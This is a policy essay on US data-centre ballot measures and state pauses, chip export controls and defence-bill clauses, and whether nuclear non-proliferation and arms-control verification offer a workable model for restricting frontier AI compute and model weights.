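The pressure would work only while buyers had no good alternative. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He warns that Chinese chipmakers could benefit in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Advanced AI chips are harder to replace than satellite parts because their makers depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The clause might work for several years, but an embargo on allies would give them a strong reason to help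 build a rival supply chain.

The bill has stayed in committee and will lapse in January. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who campaigned for a federal moratorium on data centres (*The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*). They write for an outlet that supports the cause, and even on their count these candidates will hold fewer than a tenth of the seats.

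### The local votes of November 2026

Voters have gone further than Congress. On 3 November they favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election tracker Ballotpedia.

Other counts differ mainly in their timing and in which measures they included. Early the next morning, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures, of which 33 had passed and another six were on course to pass, while five places had posted no results. Its figures came from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker with its own rule for which measures to include. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping From Angry and Organized* reported 43 of 44, and Slade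 and colleagues reported 44 of 47. Ballotpedia's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) also gives 47, but for the whole year. It adds six earlier votes to the 41 and lists four more for December. Bonatesta's count is the most reliable for election day because it accounts for every measure by type.

| What voters decided on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
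| Full ban | 5 |
| Partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| New rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejection of a measure that favoured data centres (7 of them non-binding) | 13 |
| Rejection of a new review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the result in its headline. Twenty of the ballot measures imposed a ban or a pause, and they were in only five states.

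These communities control land use, so their votes can stop a project, unlike those of New Zealand's nuclear-free towns. Sunbury, Ohio, which has fewer than 9,000 residents, banned data centres above 25 megawatts and blocked a $2 billion Amazon project. But state law often protects projects that already have approval, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, National Law Review, 2026). No state held a statewide vote. *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that a proposed ban across Ohio failed to collect the 413,487 signatures it needed, and that its backers are now aiming for November 2027.

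Most voters seem to have had local reasons. A Florida organiser told Capital B that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). National Law Review lists power, water, noise and land use as the main concerns. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) distinguishes these worries from opposition to AI research. The measures' thresholds fit this explanation, since they are set in megawatts, acres or gallons of water. A company that supplied its own power, recycled its cooling water and built far from houses would meet most of these objections and could still train any model.

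### The pauses in New York and Texas

Two governors paused large data centres in the summer of 2026 without a statute. One of them, Kathy Hochul of New York, stopped new environmental permits for a year from 14 July for sites of 50 megawatts or more, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

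The Texas pause mattered more because Texas is the country's fastest-growing market for data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to join the state's main electricity grid, and stopped new connections until it was complete. In a letter quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), he gave affordable energy, a reliable grid and water as reasons. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, although regulators expect that much of this demand will never materialise. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

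The environmental agency resumed its reviews in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the grid operator had lifted its pause on connections. The operator's audit reports are due on 10 December. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised her own pause until legislators pass stricter rules.

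Abbott's pause had large gaps. It did not cover data centres with their own power plants, such as a West Texas site where Chevron will supply Microsoft with gas power, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). It also left out sites that draw 25 to 75 megawatts, enough to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) pointed out to developers that about 50 Texas counties lie outside the main grid.

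### Slower, or somewhere else

Local restrictions have so far moved frontier AI development more than they have slowed it. A developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, so it needs only a few places that will accept a large data centre, and the United States has thousands of local governments. After New York's order, the operator Digital Realty told Reuters that investment would probably leave the state (*New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium*, 2026). The head of a climate risk company, quoted in Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*, also expected data centres to move to friendlier states. Digital Realty has an interest in discouraging moratoriums, but events in Texas support the prediction.

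Construction for the leading companies continued in Texas during the pause. By 10 September, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus it runs for OpenAI in Abilene (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). Epoch AI puts their combined capacity at 618 megawatts, enough to power about 440,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Those chips could perform 10^25 operations in less than a day. When the state began issuing permits again, the first appears to have gone to a $24 billion project by SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models.

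If many states adopted pauses at once, developers would still face delays, as well as competition for fewer sites and higher power prices. This would slow the growth of computing power and the development of the largest future models, but not work in existing data centres. It could also strengthen the companies already ahead, since National Law Review notes that existing capacity becomes more valuable when new capacity is hard to build. It would take a national rule to stop developers from moving to another state, and something like Sanders's export clause to discourage them from moving abroad.

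### Export controls in force

The United States restricts chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department decides which goods need a licence and for which destinations. Since October 2022, the department has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China.

The main test is a chip's "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. A score of 4,800 or more triggers the strictest controls. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The government can calculate this from the manufacturer's data sheet, without knowing how the chip will be used.

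The effect of a licence requirement depends on how strictly officials apply it. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to allow sales of the H200 to China, subject to third-party review and limits linked to US sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Trump had also asked for a 25 per cent fee. Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling the chip there. The administration also stopped enforcing President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the controls to countries around the world.

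Chinese companies can avoid a ban on chip shipments by renting chips in another country. A US Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November addresses this by requiring a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator may also need a licence before it starts using chips it already has to supply computing power to such a company.

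These controls set binding limits on the computing power available to frontier developers, but they do not restrain American developers, who may even find chips easier to buy. Most supporters of the controls want the United States to stay ahead of China.

### What the defence bill would add

Congress may soon write stricter controls into statute, where a president could not relax them alone. The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which a committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them by joint resolution. However, the president could veto the resolution. Congress reviews large arms sales in much the same way and has never blocked one by this route. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) records a bipartisan Senate bill of the same name, S. 4456, introduced on 30 April.

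The measure now under negotiation would go further. For at least 18 months, it would ban sales to China and other "countries of concern" of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

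Two related bills would accompany it. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in early December Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, including those made by ASML and Tokyo Electron. American officials would negotiate with allied governments before imposing the controls on foreign companies.

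None of the three measures was law in early December 2026. Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that every committee chair and party leader whose consent was needed had agreed to include them in the final version of the annual defence bill. Both chambers must still pass the bill and Trump must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The White House could still get the measures removed. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after the White House objected.

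## Fissile material compared with computing power and model weights

Export controls on chips follow the logic of nuclear non-proliferation. Governments cannot make people forget how to build something, but they can restrict a physical ingredient that the builders need. That ingredient is chips for frontier AI and fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) for nuclear weapons. However, chip controls become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Model weights are much less like fissile material, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

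### Why nuclear control works through material

Uranium from a mine cannot explode. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Weapon makers usually enrich it to about 90 per cent uranium-235. This isotope is only about 1 per cent lighter than the rest of the uranium, so each centrifuge separates them only slightly, and the uranium, as a gas, has to pass through many centrifuges in turn. About 6,000 centrifuges of the first type that Iran installed would need roughly a year to turn natural uranium into enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

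A plant of that size needs a large building, steady power and parts that few companies make, and intelligence agencies look for all of these. They do not always succeed. For example, an exile group publicly revealed the plant at Natanz in Iran in 2002. Plutonium is no easier to make in secret. It forms inside reactor fuel, and a weapon maker has to extract it from the spent fuel by reprocessing, which requires a heavily shielded plant because the fuel is intensely radioactive.

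A bomb also needs a minimum amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. An IAEA glossary gives this as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

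Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these IAEA figures as the least that a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. But physics sets a minimum somewhere in this range, however clever the bomb design.

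Because fissile material has mass, inspectors can compare a plant's records with its stock. If the records show 500 kg of plutonium and the inspectors measure 492 kg, one significant quantity (8 kg) may be missing. This method is less reliable at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA also schedules its inspections so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. Moore estimates that lowering the significant quantity for plutonium to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, which would be hard for the agency because it is already short of money.

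Controls on fissile material only partly explain why just nine countries have nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that the vast majority of countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided not to build them. Controls helped by adding to the disadvantages. Most governments and large companies want more AI, so controls on chips would have to work against much stronger demand.

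### Chips as a controlled ingredient

The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of enriched uranium, which makes chips easier to control in that respect. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) acknowledges all this but rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons.

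In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that only a handful of suppliers make the special memory AI chips need. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He expects governments to find it considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold.

This concentration may not last. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the United States tightening its controls. A phone chip falls far short of a competitive AI chip, but Huawei now ships AI chips in the hundreds of thousands.

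Chips can also be counted, so inspectors avoid the measurement errors of a plutonium plant. They have to allow for the chips' performance, much as uranium inspectors have to allow for enrichment. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, in the third quarter of 2026. These had the computing power of 2 million H100s, the standard Nvidia chip of 2023 and 2024, so each TPU was equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

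Civilian use is harder to separate from dangerous use with chips than with uranium. A power station can run on uranium enriched far too little for a bomb, and its customers receive only electricity, so a government can monitor the fuel without monitoring the customers. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Chips have no equivalent harmless grade. The same chips can train a weather model or a system that breaks into networks, and the same trained model can help design medicines or nerve agents. An inspector therefore has to examine a customer's work to find out what its chips are used for.

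Chips can also be reused, whereas a bomb destroys its fissile material. A company that has spent three months training one model can start training the next on the same chips the following day. But chips become obsolete within several years, while plutonium-239, the isotope used in weapons, has a half-life of 24,000 years. If a government stopped new sales, an unregistered stock of chips would slowly lose its value. This would help a regulator only if the chips wore out faster than developers learned to do more with them.

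### How few chips are enough

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, so lawmakers have to choose a figure, such as the 10^25 operations in the American superintelligence bill. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so it would take about 3,200 such chips to reach 10^25 in that time.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, prices 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 3,200 would cost about $100 million. They would provide 0.16 per cent of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in that quarter and draw about 4.5 megawatts, less than a quarter of the threshold in Sanders's data centre bill. Satellites can easily spot a campus with 100,000 chips, but a 4.5-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary factory.

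The number of chips needed falls as developers find better training methods, model designs and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less computation is needed to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, the 90-day run needs 3,200 ÷ *g*^*t* chips after *t* years. With threefold annual progress, it needs about 360 chips after two years. These would cost about $11 million and draw half a megawatt, roughly as much as a very large supermarket.

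The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling cost of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the results of 38 tests on a single scale of ability and found faster progress than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it. The highest prominent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025). It took several scores on an index of ten tests and measured how quickly the minimum computation used to reach each one fell across models from 2023 to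 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

That estimate is shaky because the rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two or three models. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took the spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests. The author expected a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold.

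Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Researchers have little data because developers often keep their training compute secret and the tests become too easy within a few years. The published estimates also largely leave out the later phases of training, which have produced much of the recent improvement.

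| Yearly progress | Basis | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1,600 | 800 |
| 3× | Estimate for 2012 to 2023 | 1,100 | 360 |
| 6× | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 540 | 90 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 320 | 32 |
| 16× | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 200 | 13 |
| 60× | MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 54 | 1 |

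There are reasons to expect that someone with few chips would progress more slowly than the bottom row implies. If that row were right, a single chip would be enough after two years, and a law on chips would be almost pointless. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer cut the computation needed, compared with an older design, by a factor of 6.3 in training runs of about 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. A developer with little computing power would miss some of these gains. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the pattern may not hold for models near the frontier.

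Developers who are catching up also learn from existing models. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early distilled model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training computation. A worldwide halt to new frontier models would leave imitators with only existing models to copy.

Larger models would stay out of reach for longer, so a government could still restrict the largest ones for some time after it had lost control of models at the 10^25 threshold. Training Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, would occupy 160,000 of these chips for 90 days. Two years of threefold annual progress would reduce that to about 18,000 chips, and two years of tenfold annual progress would reduce it to about 1,600.

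MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. For 16 chips to do the work of 3,200, algorithms would have to become 200 times as efficient. That would take nearly five years if efficiency tripled each year, a little over two years if it grew tenfold each year, and about fifteen months if it grew 60-fold. The treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as training. Nuclear inspectors face no similar problem. The dispute over the IAEA's figures is about whether they are eight times too high, and algorithms would improve by that factor in about two years at the threefold rate. A law on AI would need a way to lower its threshold often, but the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise it.

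### Training in many places, and computing after training

A smuggler who hides uranium in many places has to bring it together to make a bomb, but chips in separate places may be able to train a model without being brought together. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates, which requires very fast connections inside one site. In distributed training, each group of chips runs many steps separately and then shares a summary of its changes over the internet. The 3,200 chips could form 200 groups of 16, each just small enough to avoid monitoring under MIRI's draft.

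Memory limits how small the groups of chips can be. With common methods, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 1,600 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes on sixteen H100s. Developers can work around this limit if they accept slower training, but it still supports capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, one of the responses Barnett considers. He also suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic that distributed training produces, though skilled developers might disguise it. Frontier companies and smaller teams continue to publish better methods for distributed training.

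Developers also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, as "reasoning" models do. A threshold for training compute does not count this computation. In principle, a model below the threshold could become dangerous if its user ran it for long enough. Barnett points out that if this took a lot of computation, only large clusters could do it, and a government might already be monitoring those.

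After a training run, the chips can also run many copies of the model, whereas 8 kg of plutonium put into a bomb produces only that one bomb. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so one chip could in theory generate 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 3,200 chips could generate more than 6 million tokens a second, enough for over 100,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second. Real systems achieve only a fraction of this, but even a tenth would be enough for over 10,000 copies.

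### Weights as a controlled object

The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett. An internet connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in a little over two hours, and the copy works as well as the original. Inspectors can find that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a plant, but no inventory can reveal that a spy has copied a company's weights, because the company still has all of them.

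For the same reason, a developer cannot easily prove that it has deleted a model. Training spreads copies over many chips, and developers save intermediate versions. A rival government could always suspect that one copy remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. This problem would weaken the clauses in the British and American bills that require the destruction of illegal systems, although a court could still punish a company caught keeping a copy.

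Weights are useless without chips to run them, which gives a government some control after a leak, but this control is limited because even a large model can run on a few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs 13 of them, or two ordinary servers. MIRI's draft would leave up to 16 H100s unmonitored because its drafters consider today's models safe enough to run. If the weights of a dangerous model leaked, inspectors would have to look for pairs of servers instead of large data centres.

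A government can restrict a model by giving an order to the company that made it, as long as that company holds the only copies of the weights. The Australian Institute of International Affairs reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Such an order would not have worked for a model whose weights were already public.

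### Open-weight models and a national ban

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. The gap may have changed since then, and it could be wider in practical work than on tests. But even a one-year lag would be short compared with the decades that nuclear controls have had to last.

Suppose a country bans frontier training in January, and a foreign company releases a new closed model the same month. If open-weight models lag closed ones by three months, one of similar ability appears in April. Any domestic firm or university with two suitable servers can then download and run it. The ban has stopped domestic companies from building such a model, but has kept its capabilities out of the country for only about three months. To keep them out for longer, the government would also have to ban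 possession, which it could rarely enforce against private owners.

A ban on large training runs also would not stop people from modifying the downloaded model. Klyman and Piliero note that a user can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^25 threshold. Sixteen chips could perform that many operations in about a day.

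If frontier developers based in a country stop, imitators abroad lose the newest models to distil and the newest research to copy, so open-weight models would probably improve more slowly too. A country without a frontier developer cannot slow foreign models in this way.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that chips are difficult to make, like enriched uranium, and that the amount of computation largely determines how capable a model is, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the force of an explosion. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between training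 compute and performance on tests. Chips are also physical objects that a government can locate, unlike algorithms and data.

Under the plan proposed by Hendrycks and his co-authors, anyone selling a high-end chip would apply for a licence that identified the chip and the buyer. Trusted companies could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit buyers and confirm the destruction of chips that owners declared obsolete. Manufacturers could also program a chip to shut down if it left its permitted area or its licence lapsed, a safeguard that uranium does not have. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that smugglers would defeat some of these shutdown mechanisms.

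They believe that China would have its own reasons to cooperate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russian nuclear and chemical weapons material, because it was safer if its former enemy kept that material away from terrorists. By the same reasoning, the United States benefits if China keeps track of its chips.

They propose an international rule against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, since nobody could undo the release. They would protect unpublished weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing them. They think protecting weights against the most capable states would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

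This is a good case for a law on chip tracking, but it gives little support to a ban on training. Tracking is meant to keep AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, and they doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold. They would rather make developers legally liable than license them.

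The correlation shows only that more computation makes better models, not that a given capability will always need the same amount. The amount needed has been falling, as if a kilogram of uranium produced a larger explosion every year. This is a particular problem for a plan to stop terrorists, because they do not need the best model in the world. A model as capable as one that worried governments two years earlier might be enough.

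### The case against the comparison

An AI Frontiers article from June 2025 makes the strongest case against the analogy. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. The article argues that AI has no such ingredient, because smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese manufacturers can catch up in time, and better algorithms reduce the need for the newest chips. If free models are good enough for most business and military purposes, countries also have less reason to buy controlled chips.

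AI Frontiers also objects that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry, so restricting AI would sacrifice far more. It adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so a country that cannot get the best system can still gain a lot from the second best. It would therefore regulate AI through standards bodies and existing regulators, like those for medicines and aviation.

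Klyman and Piliero reach a similar conclusion, although they accept that bombs and AI models both depend on finite physical inputs. They stress how many organisations are involved. Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, and governments built two. They would rather restrict what states do with AI than what states possess. One of their examples is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships. A similar agreement could require countries to give notice of large training runs.

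AI Frontiers exaggerates the difference in scarcity. Uranium ore is fairly common and has been mined on every inhabited continent. The ability to enrich it is scarce, but Pakistan, Iran and North Korea acquired it despite export controls. The ability to make advanced chips is at least as hard to copy. A control can also be useful despite some smuggling, if smugglers get far fewer chips than they wanted.

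The argument that AI's value is gradual is convincing for ordinary AI, but less so for a ban on superintelligence. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, so that having it or not would matter as much as having a bomb, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. People who expect such a dangerous threshold can accept most of the article and still want controls on chips.

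The falling minimum is a more serious objection, and AI Frontiers mentions it only briefly. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a law on chips could restrain models at the 10^25 threshold for perhaps five years. If progress is tenfold or more, legislators would have little more than two years, and passing the law could take much of that time. Barnett concludes that governments should start tracking chips now, before they decide whether to restrict AI, because they could not reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model. Registering chips costs little compared with halting development. But he admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a government could follow his advice and still act too late.

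### What the differences mean for a statute

| Property | Fissile material | Chips | Weights | Consequence for law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Very few companies | Anyone with enough chips and skill | Register chips at the factory and at first sale |
| Visibility | Large plants, though some have stayed secret for years | Large sites are easy to find; a few hundred chips are not | A file on a portable drive | Put reporting duties on data centres and chip sellers |
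| Accounting | By weight and enrichment | By number and performance | An inventory cannot reveal copying | Require inventories of chips; require security for weights |
| Minimum for danger | A few kilograms, with a floor set by physics | Unknown, and falling by perhaps 2 to 60 times a year | One copy, plus chips to run it | Let officials lower thresholds quickly |
| Effect of use | A bomb destroys it | Reusable until obsolete | None | Regulate continuing use as well as purchase |
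| Civilian use | Mainly power stations, whose customers never handle it | Nearly every industry | Nearly every industry | Limit duties to large users and the most capable models |
| Recall | Possible: owners can surrender or dilute it | Possible if the state knows where they are | Impossible after publication | Act before training or, at the latest, before release |

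## Disarmament commitments and how they are verified

A country that bans frontier AI at home still has to convince other countries that the ban is working. Under arms control treaties, each government declares what it has. Inspectors then compare the declaration with records and physical stock, and visit sites to look for anything undeclared. If they find a breach, the other members decide how to respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes all these steps and also requires its members to pass criminal laws.

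### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Each had 30 days after joining to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that had made them. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation in The Hague then checked the stocks and watched their destruction. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, but most chemists work for companies and universities. Article VII therefore requires each member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state to do. Each member must also apply this law to its citizens abroad and set up a national authority to deal with the inspectors.

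Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, a month before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anyone who makes, holds, transfers or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life, and the ban applies to British nationals and companies overseas. By contrast, the British superintelligence bill would not cover a British engineer who helped to build a superintelligence entirely in California.

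The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory. The organisation's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. The British Act gives the inspectors a legal right of entry, without which a company could refuse to admit them, and makes it an offence to obstruct them.

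These rules would not work for AI without changes. A company could move or erase many files in 108 hours, and inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would need to see the computers that the host is allowed to log off.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A country that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. National law can also weaken these inspections. The 1998 US statute that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Anyone negotiating an AI treaty would need to read the other side's statutes as closely as the treaty itself.

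Inspectors can miss weapons that a country does not declare, as happened in Syria. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors accounted for and other countries helped to remove and destroy. But the declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 a sarin attack that UN-backed investigators attributed to the Syrian government killed more than 80 people. In 2021 the other members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights.

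### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and given them up. It had six finished devices when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990. Technicians melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that September.

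The government did not mention the bombs, and the treaty did not require it to report weapons it no longer had. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. The inspectors soon suspected a weapons programme anyway because they found a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal.

The IAEA's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* states that member states had asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. Interviews that PNNL, an American national laboratory, collected in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* distinguish this from checking that the inventory was correct. Inspectors can check correctness by measuring what they are shown, to confirm that everything on the list exists as described. To judge whether anything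 was missing from the list, they had to reconstruct the history of South Africa's nuclear programme.

The main evidence came from the pilot plant that had enriched the uranium. Enrichment sorts atoms without creating or destroying any, so the uranium-235 that enters a plant must equal the uranium-235 in the product plus what remains in the waste. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how a team of senior inspectors began in November 1991 to compare operating and accounting records from the production years with the quantity and composition of the material. The work took months. If more uranium-235 had gone in than the product and waste contained, South Africa might have been hiding the difference.

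Errors in measuring the waste make this calculation uncertain. Suppose a plant produced 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent and left 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. It would have used about 220 tonnes of natural uranium, nearly all of which became waste. An error of 0.01 percentage points in measuring the waste's uranium-235 content would shift the balance by about 22 kg of uranium-235, close to the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. South Africa's figures did not balance at first, but after further study the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

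De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. Von Baeckmann and colleagues report that the IAEA then added nuclear weapons experts to its team and extended its task to the former weapons programme. They count seven devices, probably including one that South Africa never finished. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), the government invited the inspectors to every site connected with the programme. The inspectors studied the records of the dismantling and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. Later that year parliament passed a law controlling goods and technology related to weapons of mass destruction.

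South Africa told inspectors that it had already destroyed all the weapon components, drawings and computer software, according to *South Africa* (2023), an archive's copy of a briefing written during the inspections. The inspectors could not check all of this, and nobody could rule out that an engineer had kept a set of drawings. The IAEA could tolerate that doubt because drawings are of little use without uranium, and the uranium was under safeguards.

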